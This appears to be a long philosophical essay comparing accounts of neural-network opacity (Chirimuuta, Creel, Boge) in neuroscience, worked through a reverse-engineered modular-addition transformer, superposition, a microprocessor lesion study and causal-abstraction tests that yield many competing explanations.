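Chirimuuta names four characteristics of the older models that the networks lack. The first is *visualisability*, meaning that the older models come with a picture of how neurons might be connected to produce the responses, which researchers can also use to decide what to look for in the tissue. A diagram of the network's layers does not serve this purpose, because its units do not stand for neurons. The older models also have explicit theoretical assumptions, for instance that the intended movement is a sum of many neurons' preferences. They are linear or nearly so, which means that a change in one input has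 a proportionate effect regardless of the other inputs. Finally, they are functionally transparent.

The four overlap a good deal. The assumption that neurons' preferences add up also makes the population vector linear, and the picture of the arrows illustrates it. Linearity is not essential, since anyone can foresee what the exclusive-or network will do even though no linear model can compute the same function. Chirimuuta says that nonlinearity makes qualitative prediction harder, but not impossible if the model is functionally transparent.

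Chirimuuta adapts the term "functional transparency" from Creel, who uses it to mean knowing which algorithm a program carries out. Chirimuuta uses it to mean knowing the learned function. This is a weaker requirement, since one can know the function without knowing which algorithm computes it. It is enough for Chirimuuta because she wants to know which function the neurons compute.

But in one sense scientists already know the learned function. The neuroscientist Jessica Thompson, in *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence*, points out that they have all of a network's parameters and therefore know exactly which function it implements. Chirimuuta says that there is no method for recovering the function from networks of this size. Both can be right, because a network's layout and weights together make up a formula, but when the network is large,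 nobody can do anything with that formula except compute. So the scientists lack a usable form of the function, and usability in this sense is hard to tell apart from intelligibility.

### The trade-off

Chirimuuta starts from evidence that neurons in these areas compute complicated nonlinear functions under natural conditions. To predict their responses across such conditions, a model must approximate those functions closely. Such a model is too complicated for anyone to foresee its behaviour, while a simple model's behaviour is foreseeable only because the model omits most of the complexity. The models are therefore "either very intelligible, or predictively accurate, but not both".

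The strongest step in Chirimuuta's argument is her claim that the problem would remain even if researchers learned to reverse-engineer their networks. An explicit equation for the learned function would be nonlinear and have far more terms than the older models, and a neuroscientist could not tell by looking at it how a change in one variable would affect the result. She concludes that networks may become more intelligible than they are now, but will always be less intelligible than the simple models they replaced.

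A decoder quickly becomes harder to reason with as its equation includes interactions between neurons. For one direction of movement, a linear decoder for 100 neurons has 100 coefficients, one of which gives the effect of an extra spike from neuron 7. Including a term for every pair of neurons adds 4,950 coefficients and makes the effect of neuron 7 depend on what the other 99 are doing. Terms for every group of three add another 161,700. A scientist could have all the coefficients on paper and still need a computer to find out whether an extra spike moves the cursor left or right.

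However, some long equations have short equivalents. If all 4,950 pairs had the same coefficient, the pair terms would reduce to that coefficient times half the difference between the square of the summed rates and the sum of the squared rates, which a scientist can reason with. The number of terms therefore doesn't determine whether a function is intelligible, and only research on trained decoders can show whether they contain regularities of this kind. Chirimuuta has good reason to expect that most of the complexity will remain after any such simplification, but she hasn't shown that this is necessarily so.

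Her conclusion is also comparative. A model can be less intelligible than the population vector and still intelligible enough to teach scientists something.

She also limits the claim to models that are supposed to represent the functions neurons compute. It does not automatically extend to networks whose layers stand for actual regions of the brain. She accepts that elsewhere in science a single model can be both accurate and intelligible, but she expects a trade-off wherever a system has many nonlinear dependencies that simple functions approximate badly, especially if scientists want predictions that hold outside the laboratory. If neuroscientists had wanted to predict only responses to bars of light, the early models might have been enough. On her account, the trade-off comes from the complexity of the brain under natural conditions, and neural networks only reveal it.

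### Understanding from false models

If Chirimuuta is right, the models that give scientists understanding are false, and more accurate models give them less understanding. This conflicts with *factive* accounts of understanding, which require explanations to be true or approximately true. She takes the conflict as a reason to prefer a non-factive account, as de Regt and the philosophers Catherine Elgin and Angela Potochnik do. On such an account, understanding may rest on idealisations, which deliberately distort a complex system to make it easier to comprehend. The distortions help because a model that copied the brain in every respect would be as hard to comprehend as the brain.

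Chirimuuta grants that the networks explain in Hempel's sense, because they show what response to expect. But they do not explain why neurons compute this function and not another. The early visual models suggest an answer. Neighbouring points in a scene usually have similar brightness, so a cell that subtracts the light around a point from the light at the point avoids sending the same information repeatedly. Nobody can compare the function with a principle like this while it is hidden in a network's weights.

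Chirimuuta's case for the non-factive account assumes that the false models give understanding, which a factivist need not grant. She points out that researchers kept using the population vector after tests had contradicted its assumptions, but this shows only that the model was useful. A factivist could also say that the model gives understanding through what it gets right, which is that many neurons with different preferences jointly determine a movement. Either way, there would still be a trade-off between accuracy and ease of reasoning, which is compatible with non-factive understanding but does not require it.

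Chirimuuta considers it reasonable to assume that models with better predictions represent the neural computation more accurately. Nautilus' *AI is helping scientists explain the brain* describes a 2020 study in which Tatiana Engel and Mikhail Genkin tested this kind of assumption on artificial data from systems whose internal dynamics they knew. The models that predicted best were sometimes the furthest from the core features of the system that had generated the data. This is a weaker objection to Chirimuuta than it might seem, because her models only have to match the function from stimulus to response, not the process behind it. But it suggests that a network that predicts neurons' responses may not work the way the neurons do.

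### Is there really a trade-off?

Crook and Kästner, in *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, deny any fundamental trade-off between prediction and understanding. They agree that complex models are harder to understand than simple ones. But neuroscientists want to understand the brain, and models are only a means to that end. They argue that Chirimuuta confuses how easy a model is to understand with how much it can help us understand the brain.

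Crook and Kästner illustrate this with a behaviour that depends on five factors. Bob predicts it with x1 + x2, a model he understands perfectly. Alice has an accurate model with all five factors but only partly grasps it. She estimates 0.8x1 + 0.9x2 + 0.7x3 + 0.2x4 in her head, sometimes mixes up the weights, and always leaves out the fifth factor. If every factor equals 10 and the fifth should have a weight of 0.1, the correct answer is 27. Bob predicts 20, and Alice predicts 26 if she doesn't mix up the weights. They conclude that, other things being equal, Alice understands the behaviour better.

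The example does not apply to Chirimuuta's cases, because Alice's model is also intelligible by de Regt's criterion. It is linear, and she can see that raising x1 raises the prediction. If she had a recurrent network instead of her formula, she could not make even a rough estimate in her head. The example also relies on better prediction being a sign of better understanding, and by that measure someone who owned an oracle would understand the most.

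Crook and Kästner have a stronger example in a study of working memory by Kozachkov and colleagues (2022), who trained recurrent networks to hold items in memory over a delay. Some of the networks had connections whose strength could change briefly, as many neuroscientists believe happens in the brain. Both kinds of network coped with distractions, but those with changeable connections held up better when they lost some of their connections, and their activity was more like that of the primate prefrontal cortex. This supports a hypothesis about the brain without anyone having to work out what the weights meant. Chirimuuta could answer that these networks represent a mechanism and so fall outside her claim. Crook and Kästner think that such networks and the motor decoders raise the same problem. But the study can support the hypothesis because a feature of the network corresponds to a feature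 of the brain, and the motor decoders offer no such correspondence.

Crook and Kästner also distinguish two reasons why a network may be opaque. Training does not supply an explanation of how the network works, and any explanation researchers find later may not be simple. Crook and Kästner hope to overcome the first problem by reverse engineering. Cammarata and colleagues (2021) found that more than 50,000 parameters for detecting curves in an image classifier called InceptionV1 carry out an algorithm that can be described in a few English sentences. They checked the description by designing that part of the network again from scratch. This is good evidence that many weights can implement something simple, although InceptionV1 was not built as a model of the brain and curve detection is only a small part of what it does.

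Chirimuuta would probably reply that a few sentences cannot capture everything that 50,000 parameters do. Scientists would then get their understanding from a simplified description and their best predictions from the full network, so the trade-off between understanding and prediction would remain. How serious it is would depend on how much worse the simplified version performs, which researchers can measure.

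De Regt's distinctions help both sides. Thompson explains that De Regt separates understanding a theory from understanding a phenomenon, much as Crook and Kästner do, but holds that the first is necessary for the second. This supports Chirimuuta's inference from an unintelligible model to a lack of understanding. But standards of intelligibility change, and Thompson thinks networks are already becoming more intelligible as researchers develop better tools. She also doubts that simplicity is a guide to truth, and quotes a comparison of a fixed preference for simple theories to a broken thermometer that always reads zero.

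Colaço, Poldrack and colleagues, in *Do DNNs explain the visual system?*, add that besides not understanding the model, scientists may not understand how it maps onto the brain. Researchers often connect a network's units to neurons' firing rates by fitting a linear equation. It is far from obvious what the fitted equation means, and reverse engineering the network would not necessarily tell them.

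Much of the dispute disappears if we consider what a whole laboratory can do. Crook and Kästner stress that scientists rarely rely on a single model, and a team can use a recurrent network to move a robotic arm while using the population vector to reason about the motor cortex. Chirimuuta's argument is about individual models, and she ends her paper by asking whether science should keep a place for intelligible ones that predict less well. If the team needs both models, each one does trade intelligibility against predictive accuracy, but the team as a whole may not have to.

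### Prediction without understanding, 2024–2026

Chirimuuta's book *The Brain Abstracted* (2024) extends the argument to the history of neuroscience. In *Making Things Simple, Making Simple Things*, Chirimuuta summarises the book's view that scientific knowledge comes from researchers interacting with the things they study, which they simplify in order to control. She calls this view *haptic realism*, after the sense of active touch. On this view, the things science helps people understand are, strictly speaking, artefacts made from natural things, such as specially bred laboratory animals or simplified conceptual stand-ins. Neuroscientists now use artificial networks as stand-ins for networks in the brain, although the makers of these artefacts do not understand them well either.

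The book makes the paper's closing question harder to answer. If scientists simplify mainly to gain practical control, and opaque networks provide more control, the practical case for simple models weakens. Some neuroscientists have proposed defining understanding as the ability to predict and control. Chirimuuta rejects this definition in the 2020 paper because it would settle the question only by changing what "understanding" means.

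These models have since grown larger. The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, reports that in April 2025 Eric Wang and colleagues published a model trained on recordings from about 135,000 neurons in the visual cortex of mice. It predicts responses to new stimuli and generalizes to new mice. *How Neural is a Neural Foundation Model?* (2025) examines this model as a physiologist would examine a brain, by recording how its units respond to chosen stimuli over time. The paper's stated reason is that the black-box nature of such models limits their use for understanding the brain.

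In *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2026) compares the situation to Ptolemy's astronomy, which made good predictions for a thousand years by adding circles to circles. Newton's law hardly improved the predictions, but it was short enough for scientists to reason with, and it also covered falling apples and the tides. Zador calls this kind of shortening "compression" and argues that it lets scientists carry an idea from one domain to another. He admits that the public might be content with predictions alone if they led to new treatments.

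Zador's main evidence, in his essay for The Transmitter, is an experiment by Keyon Vafa and colleagues. They simulated tens of millions of planetary orbits from Newton's laws and trained a transformer, the type of network behind current chatbots, to predict where the planets would go. Its predictions were very accurate, but when they trained it further to give the gravitational forces, its answers implied different laws for different parts of the data. Zador infers that it had learned a patchwork of rules of thumb. At the least, it had not stored Newton's law in a form that the further training could use.

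Zador and Chirimuuta both want to preserve understanding, but their examples differ on which kind of model generalises. In Zador's, only the compact theory does. In Chirimuuta's example of the retina, the opaque network generalised from flicker to natural scenes, and the compact models failed. Part of the difference is that natural scenes are new inputs to the same cells, whereas falling apples are a new kind of phenomenon. The rest depends on whether the brain has anything like a law of gravitation. Newton's law avoids the trade-off between simplicity and accuracy, and Chirimuuta doubts that neuroscientists will find its equivalent for neurons under natural conditions. The Transmitter's *Why neural foundation models work* leaves the question open. It notes that patterns of neural activity are often similar across animals, which suggests shared rules, but says that models with so many parameters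 may never yield anything people can easily reason with.

Accurate prediction can leave out causes as well as intelligibility. The Transmitter's *Trading places* gives the example of L-DOPA, a drug that relieves the symptoms of Parkinson's disease by raising dopamine levels and can also cause headaches. A program might successfully use headaches to predict relief from Parkinson's symptoms, yet curing a patient's headache would not bring those symptoms back. The prediction rule is intelligible, but it gets the causes wrong. To find the causes, researchers have to intervene in the system and see which predictions still hold.

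Researchers can apply the same approach to the networks. The Transmitter's *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms* proposes treating language models somewhat as biologists treat laboratory animals. Researchers would identify mechanisms inside a model, disturb them, and test which ones account for its resemblance to the brain. This is close to the programme that Crook and Kästner recommend. The proposal accepts Chirimuuta's point that researchers learn little from a good predictive score alone, and its success depends on finding mechanisms simple enough to reason about.

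## Where the three accounts disagree: one small network judged by each

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a transformer to add two numbers modulo 113 and then worked out from its weights how it does so. The mechanism they found is simple enough to reason about. Each account of opacity should let us state what people learned about this network from the analysis.

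### Adding on a clock with 113 hours

Addition modulo 113 works like adding hours on a clock. Totals that reach 113 start again from 0, so 60 + 70 is 17. The network receives the two numbers as arbitrary symbols, so nothing in the input indicates that 61 comes after 60. An attention step combines information from the two symbols, a layer of 512 hidden units processes the result, and the network outputs a score for each of the 113 possible answers. The network has roughly 227,000 weights, judging by the dimensions Nanda and colleagues give.

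The team trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest. It soon answered every training pair correctly but did badly on the others, as a network that had memorised its examples would. After about 10,000 passes through the training pairs, its test accuracy rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this late jump *grokking*.

The trained network places each number on a circle, like a clock face with 113 hours of about 3.19 degrees each. On such a face, 60 is at 191.2 degrees and 70 is at 223.0. The angles add up to 414.2 degrees, which is one full turn plus 54.2 degrees, the position of 17. The network stores each angle as a sine and a cosine, and combines them using two identities from school trigonometry, where w is the angle per hour:

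cos(wa + wb) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

sin(wa + wb) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

For each possible answer c, it then computes cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.

One circle would not be reliable, because if 17 is the correct answer, 18 still scores 0.998. The network uses five circles, on which consecutive numbers are 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 hours apart. On the first, 18 scores only 0.71, but 25 scores 0.998 because eight steps of 14 hours make 112, one hour short of a full turn. Each circle has near-ties in different places, so adding the scores separates the correct answer from the rest. If all five circles counted equally, the correct answer would score 5 and no other answer would score more than about 2.6.

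### The evidence for this procedure

Nanda and colleagues first noticed that activity throughout the network rises and falls in regular waves as the input numbers increase. When they broke down the weights that encode the numbers into waves, only six frequencies were appreciably strong, and later parts of the network made significant use of five of them. The weights from the hidden units to the answers match ten waves, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies, with an error of less than 0.55%. For 433 of the 512 hidden units, a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency accounts for more than 85% of the variation in the unit's activity.

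A network could show these patterns without relying on them, so the team also tested the effect of removing them. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores greatly increased the loss, while removing any other frequency did no harm. Removing everything except the five reduced the loss by 70%. When the team erased the ten waves from the hidden units' output, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than giving every answer the same score.

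The team's claim to have fully reverse-engineered the procedure is slightly too strong. The five-frequency formula accounts for 95% of the variation in the scores, and 79 hidden units do not fit the single-frequency description well. The tidied network's scores also differ somewhat from the trained network's, although they are better. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) accepts that the network uses these waves but says it is still challenging to fully understand how transformers do modular addition, particularly in theory.

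### Other networks, other procedures

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks to add modulo 59 and found that some use a different procedure. They call the procedure described above the Clock and the new one the Pizza. A Pizza network also places numbers on circles, but it uses the midpoint between the two numbers instead of adding their angles. On a clock face, the midpoint of 3 and 5 lies on the line from the centre to 4, and so does the midpoint of 2 and 6. The midpoint of 9 and 11 lies on the same line extended through the centre to 10, which is opposite 4. All three pairs add up to 8 modulo 12, so the network only has to determine which line the midpoint is on.

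The Pizza works badly for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. On a clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, so the midpoint can't distinguish a sum of 8 from a sum of 10. With 59 numbers there are no exact opposites, but near-opposites still produce weak scores. The score of the correct answer in a Pizza network therefore depends on the difference between the two inputs, whereas in an ideal Clock it would not. When Zhong and colleagues removed all but one of the circles from one network, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in its scores and the Clock formula for about 75%.

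Small changes in a network's design determine which procedure it learns. Stronger attention favours the Clock, and wider layers favour the Pizza. Zhong and colleagues suggest this is because the Clock requires multiplication, which attention can do, while the Pizza requires only absolute values, which ordinary hidden units compute easily.

Many networks seem to use neither procedure. Only 34.31% of the one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles. Others arranged them along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left these arrangements for later study. Their threshold for a circle was strict, so some of the excluded networks may have used near-circles. Still, researchers cannot assume that a correct analysis of one network explains how another adds.

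More recent work keeps the original finding but states it more cautiously. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) says that networks "frequently" add by means of such waves. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), a workshop paper, reexamines networks trained to multiply modulo 113. These had seemed to use a dense mixture of frequencies, which suggested a fundamentally different and less interpretable algorithm. The paper argues that researchers had looked for the wrong kind of wave because they ordered the numbers by size. Modulo 113, every number from 1 to 112 is a power of 3, so two numbers can be multiplied by adding their exponents. For example, 7 is 3⁸ and 81 is 3⁴, so their product is 3¹², which is 2. When the numbers are ordered by exponent, a few clear frequencies appear, and the network turns out to multiply by adding exponents.

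### Which algorithm, and how the weights carry it out

On Creel's account, the main gain is functional transparency, because the researchers now know which procedure leads from the two numbers to the answer. They have also gained a good deal of structural transparency, since they can say which weights turn numbers into angles and which hidden units handle which frequency (44 units handle frequency 14, for example). Run transparency has hardly changed, because the researchers already knew the training data and could record any run.

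The gain in functional transparency depended on the gain in structural transparency. Nanda and colleagues had no documentation to consult, so they identified the algorithm by working out what the weights do. Researchers can now tell a Clock from a Pizza by their scores alone, but only because someone has already analysed both. The two forms of transparency are therefore harder to gain separately in a trained network than in an ordinary program.

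Creel also observes that groups of units in an image classifier have fuzzy boundaries, which makes it hard to trace a fault to one group and correct it. The groups in the addition network have much sharper boundaries because most units respond mainly to one frequency. Researchers can also remove a frequency and see what happens. Her observation may be true of most networks, but it is not true of all.

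### What the network learned, and how it got there

The analysis removes most of the what-opacity, because it gives a fairly clear answer to Boge's question of what the network learned. The network learned the circular order of the numbers from fewer than 4,000 sums written in arbitrary symbols, although nobody had given it this order or labelled it in the data.

Researchers could recognise the order because they already knew modular arithmetic. With multiplication, the network had also picked up a regularity, but it was invisible to anyone who arranged the numbers by size. Boge expects a more serious version of this problem when scientists lack the right concepts. Here, mathematicians had long known about the exponents needed to reveal the regularity, so researchers only had to think of using them.

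How-opacity has decreased less. Nanda and colleagues divide training into three phases. The network memorised the training pairs in the first 1,400 passes. It then gradually built the circular procedure until about pass 9,400, while its accuracy on new pairs stayed low. That accuracy jumped only in the third phase, when the network shed the memorised answers. They attribute much of this to weight decay, a setting that steadily shrinks the weights during training, because the circular procedure solves the task with smaller weights than memorising does. The late jump did not occur without weight decay or something similar.

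The team could not predict when the jump would come, and the three phases do not explain why training settled on the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) attributes the jump to competition between a memorising part of the network and a generalising part, but it only hypothesises that no other parts matter for the loss. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* sets out to test whether a network can skip memorisation if its design rules out other solutions.

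*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) uses this network to illustrate that reverse engineering can show how a network learns as well as how it works. To follow the circular procedure during training, Nanda and colleagues repeatedly measured how well the network performed with only the five frequencies and how well it performed without them. They could do this because they already knew which frequencies the finished network used. They reduced how-opacity by first reducing what-opacity, so in this case the two problems were not as independent as Boge's account suggests. A frequency also doesn't fit neatly on either side of his division, because it describes both a pattern in the weights and a regularity in the numbers.

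### Foreseeing what the network will do

Anyone who knows that the network adds correctly can predict that it will give 17 for 60 and 70 by doing a small sum, without following the network's own arithmetic. This prediction shows little about whether the network is intelligible in Chirimuuta's sense, because people could predict the output of a sealed box that always added correctly in the same way. A better test is whether people can predict what the network will do when something unusual happens.

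Someone who understands how the network works can predict much of its behavior. They can tell from the five circles that a network left with only the first will have trouble telling 17 from 25, and from the Pizza algorithm that a network using it will struggle with numbers on opposite sides of a circle. When Zhong and colleagues left a Pizza network with a single circle, its accuracy did fall to zero at particular differences between the inputs. But they were surprised to find that a Clock network with one circle gave scores that varied with the sum, and they could only conjecture why.

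Chirimuuta grants that illuminating analyses are possible for very small networks, but size does not explain why the addition network is intelligible. The digit network has fewer than twice as many weights and remains opaque. The addition network is easier to understand because a short, exact rule exists for its task. This fits her view that the trade-off between accuracy and intelligibility comes from the complexity of what scientists are modelling. Her comparative claim also holds here, because a one-line program that adds modulo 113 is still easier to reason with than the network's five circles. But the program is just as accurate as the network, so there is no trade-off in this case.

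### Different questions about the same network

The table compares the three accounts.

| | Creel | Boge | Chirimuuta |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is unknown? | Which algorithm a system carries out, how the code realises it, or what happened on one run | How training changed the function, and which features of the data it uses | How a model will behave, unless one calculates |
| Which object is opaque? | Any complex computational system | The training of a network | A model of the function that neurons compute |
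| What standard applies? | Knowing whatever the task at hand requires | Knowing the features well enough to look for the mechanism behind them | Foreseeing characteristic results without exact calculation |
| Is it special to deep networks? | No, climate models and cosmology software have it too | What-opacity is, how-opacity is not | No, it arises wherever an accurate model has to be complicated |
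| What would reduce it? | Methods aimed at one form of transparency at a time | Tests of which features matter, and sometimes new concepts | Reverse engineering, but only in part |
| What is lost meanwhile? | Finding artefacts, and some scientific explanations | An explanation of what the network has discovered | An understanding of why neurons compute this function and not another |

Many of the differences in the table arise because Boge, Creel and Chirimuuta ask different questions. The Clock and the Pizza, for example, are procedures that both rely on positions on a circle, so Boge's question about features has much the same answer for both, while Creel's question about the algorithm does not. A person could therefore know exactly which features a network uses without knowing what it does with them. The networks may also differ by Chirimuuta's standard, since Zhong and colleagues call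 the Pizza less intuitive than the Clock, although still comprehensible.

The accounts also concern different objects. Boge can say that the addition network's training is still partly opaque while Creel says that the trained network is functionally transparent, and both can be right. Likewise, scientists could learn which algorithm a motor decoder carries out and still lack the intelligibility that Chirimuuta wants.

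### Two real disagreements

The accounts disagree about whether better methods can restore what opacity takes away. Creel is hopeful, Chirimuuta expects a lasting loss in the cases she discusses, and Boge thinks the outcome depends on whether scientists have or can develop the concepts they need.

The addition network shows that a loss of this kind is not always permanent. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the network's scores with the five-frequency formula, the test loss fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸, so the short description did not worsen performance. The same test on a motor decoder would show how serious Chirimuuta's trade-off is. The addition network can't show this, because nobody doubted that addition has a simple rule.

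The second disagreement is about whether deep networks pose a new problem. Boge says they do, because of what-opacity, while Creel treats them as one kind of opaque system among many. The addition network is hardly deep, with one layer of attention and one of hidden units, yet nobody knew what it had learned until researchers analysed it.

Depth does seem to make the problem worse. Zhong and colleagues trained networks with two, three and four layers, of which only about 10%, 12% and 6%, respectively, arranged the numbers in circles. They worked out the procedures of only these circular networks. Depth therefore seems to increase what-opacity rather than cause it. This supports Søgaard's doubt that the problem is unique to deep networks, but it does little to weaken Boge's contrast with simulations, since the addition network found the circular order in its data.

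## Why the weights do not settle which algorithm a network carries out

The Clock and the Pizza are different procedures for computing the same sums, and researchers had to examine the internals of trained networks to find out which one each network carries out. But the procedure cannot always be simply read off the weights, because the same weights can fit more than one description, as even networks with two hidden units show.

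### Two ways to compute exclusive or

The exclusive-or network discussed at the start counts the inputs that are 1 and cancels a count of two. Another network gets the same four answers by measuring how far apart the inputs are:

h1 = max(x1 − x2, 0)

h2 = max(x2 − x1, 0)

y = h1 + h2

| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | Output of this difference network | Output of the counting network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
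| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The networks agree when each input is 0 or 1, and disagree on the last two rows. They also break in different ways. If h2 always gave 0, the counting network would fail only when both inputs are 1, and the difference network would fail only when x1 is 0 and x2 is 1.

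Extra inputs expose the difference here, but they don't always. Consider a network with three hidden units:

y = 2·max(x1 − x2, 0) − max(x1, 0) + max(x2, 0)

One network computes x2 − x1 and adds a correction if the result is below zero. Its output equals the difference network's whenever neither input is negative. Someone could therefore know a network's output for every input it will ever receive without knowing its procedure.

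Weights can also differ without affecting anything. Swapping two hidden units, together with their connections, changes the order of the numbers in the file but not what the network computes. The 512 hidden units of the digit network can stand in about 10¹¹⁶⁶ different orders. Rescaling is just as harmless. In the counting network, one can double the weights going into h1 and halve the weight coming out:

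h1 = max(2x1 + 2x2, 0)

y = ½·h1 − 2·h2

In many networks, a unit outputs max(z, 0), where z is the weighted sum of its inputs plus a bias. Multiplying the unit's incoming weights and bias by any positive number c and dividing its outgoing weights by c leaves the network's output unchanged, because max(cz, 0) = c·max(z, 0). A weight-by-weight comparison may therefore show no resemblance between networks that compute exactly the same function.

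These variations are mostly a nuisance, since one can sort the units and fix their scale before comparing. A single set of weights that allows several descriptions is harder to deal with. In the difference network, h1 is 1 when x1 is true and x2 is false, and h2 is 1 in the opposite case. Because they are never both 1, two people who read the weights correctly may still describe the last step differently, one as "or" and the other as "exclusive or". These are different algorithms, but both fit all four cases.

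### Features spread over many units

In such small networks, one can state each hidden unit's role in a sentence. Even so, no single hidden unit of the difference network records whether the inputs differ. That information is in the sum of the two hidden units' outputs. Researchers call this a distributed representation because it spreads one feature over several units.

A unit can also take part in several features. Suppose a layer holds only two numbers but has to record three features, A, B and C. One solution is to give each feature its own direction in the plane, 120 degrees from the others:

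A = (1, 0)

B = (−0.5, 0.87)

C = (−0.5, −0.87)

To check for a feature, a later unit multiplies the two stored numbers by the corresponding numbers in that feature's direction, adds the products and replaces a negative total with zero. If only A is present, the check gives 1 for A and 0 for B and C. If A and B are both present, the layer holds (0.5, 0.87), and the checks for A and B each give only 0.5. This works well if the features rarely occur together. But someone who looks only at the first number can't tell B from C, because either one alone makes it −0.5.

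*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports that the units of language models are typically *polysemantic*, meaning that each performs many seemingly unrelated functions. The paper attributes this partly to superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has units and so cannot reserve a unit for each. Researchers therefore have to look for directions instead of units, but there are infinitely many directions, and the weights do not show which ones matter.

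### A chip whose workings everyone knows

Neuroscientists have long tried to use the activity of many small parts to infer the computation they perform together. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested neuroscientific methods on a system for which the right answer was already known, the MOS 6502 processor. This chip ran the Apple I computer, and a nearly identical one ran Atari's game console. Other researchers had photographed the chip and reconstructed its 3,510 transistors so accurately that a simulation could run the original games. Jonas and Kording could therefore record or remove any transistor.

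Jonas and Kording removed one transistor at a time from a simulated microprocessor and checked whether each of three games would still start. Removing any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Removing any of the remaining 385 stopped some games but not others. Jonas and Kording say it would be "grossly misleading" to conclude that one of these is a "Donkey Kong transistor", because the transistors perform simple operations, such as parts of an addition, and none is specific to one game.

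Recording the transistors' activity was no more reliable. A few of them switched on at rates that depended strongly on the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, although they had no direct connection with it. A statistical summary of all the transistors correctly picked out the chip's clock and the signal for reading and writing memory, but knowing about these explains little about how the chip computes.

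Jonas and Kording wanted an account like the one engineering students learn, in which the processor fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and has an arithmetic unit carry it out on stored numbers. The arithmetic unit contains adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. None of the methods recovered this hierarchy.

The test was harsher than it had to be. Jonas and Kording describe their use of the methods as naive, and they simulated only the start of each game. They suggest that removing transistors would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation. Researchers can train a network to do this, as Nanda and colleagues did with addition. But Jonas and Kording knew it was a mistake to call a transistor a "Donkey Kong transistor" because they had the designers' account of the chip. A trained network has no such account, so the same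 mistake would be harder to notice.

More removals may not be a practical solution. According to The Transmitter, the number of interventions needed to understand a circuit fully grows exponentially with the number of units in the worst case, because researchers may have to silence the units in every combination. Such experiments can also link a function to the wrong part of a network, and changing weights outside the identified part can alter the same behaviour.

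### Interventions as a test

A network does not carry out an algorithm just because it gives the same outputs. A stricter proposal, *causal abstraction*, also requires the intermediate steps to correspond, so that changing a step in the algorithm has the same effect as changing the matching part of the network. Creel's account lacks a test of whether two sets of weights carry out the same algorithm, and causal abstraction could supply one.

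Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) describe the test in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, using definitions from Beckers and Halpern and from Geiger and colleagues. A researcher writes the algorithm as a set of variables, each calculated from earlier ones, and assigns a separate part of the network to each variable. She then runs the network on one input but replaces the activity of one part with the activity it has on another input. She makes the same replacement for the matching variable in the algorithm and compares the two outputs. The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the proportion of these replacements for which the outputs match.

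Swapping a hidden unit's value from one run into another can settle whether the last step of the difference network is "or" or "exclusive or", if we count any output above ½ as true. On the input (0, 1), h1 is 0 and h2 is 1. On (1, 0), h1 is 1. Using that value for h1 in the run on (0, 1) makes both hidden units 1, which never happens normally, and the output is 2, which counts as true. "Or" gives true when both of its inputs are true, while "exclusive or" gives false, so the result supports "or".

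Superposition complicates the test, because a variable may not have any units to itself. Geiger and colleagues therefore let the researcher transform a layer's activity before making a swap. In the difference network, she could replace h1 and h2 with their sum and their difference. The sum then records whether the inputs differ, and the difference records which one is larger. She swaps one of these quantities and reverses the transformation to recover h1 and h2. In large networks, gradient descent searches for a suitable transformation. Geiger and colleagues consider only linear transformations, which amount to choosing a new set of directions.

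### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether tests like these rule out all but one explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute the exclusive-or function. The network was small enough for them to list every candidate explanation, whereas researchers usually stop after finding one that works.

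They searched in two ways. First, they looked for circuits, parts of the network that compute exclusive or when everything else is removed, and interpreted the units in each circuit as logic gates. They found 85 circuits, with an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or 45,543 in all. Second, they started from an algorithm and looked for places in the network that might carry it out. They tried only two algorithms and found 159 ways of matching them to the network, all with perfect interchange intervention accuracy and at least one for each algorithm.

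As Méloux and colleagues increased the size of the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when they started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms. No network had only one circuit interpretation. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four gates. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

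These totals exaggerate the disagreement somewhat. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even when they give the same algorithm and differ only in where they place it in the network. Also, a circuit that works in isolation isn't necessarily what the whole network relies on. Several circuits may contribute together, as the five circles do in the addition network, and then the number 85 partly measures redundancy. The two algorithms that both passed every swap are harder to explain away, because interventions were supposed to decide between competing algorithms.

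One reply is that uniqueness doesn't matter. If an explanation only has to predict what a network will do and help people control it, several explanations may serve equally well. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which rest on different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. This attitude is reasonable for an engineer, but adopting it means giving up on the question of which algorithm the network carries out.

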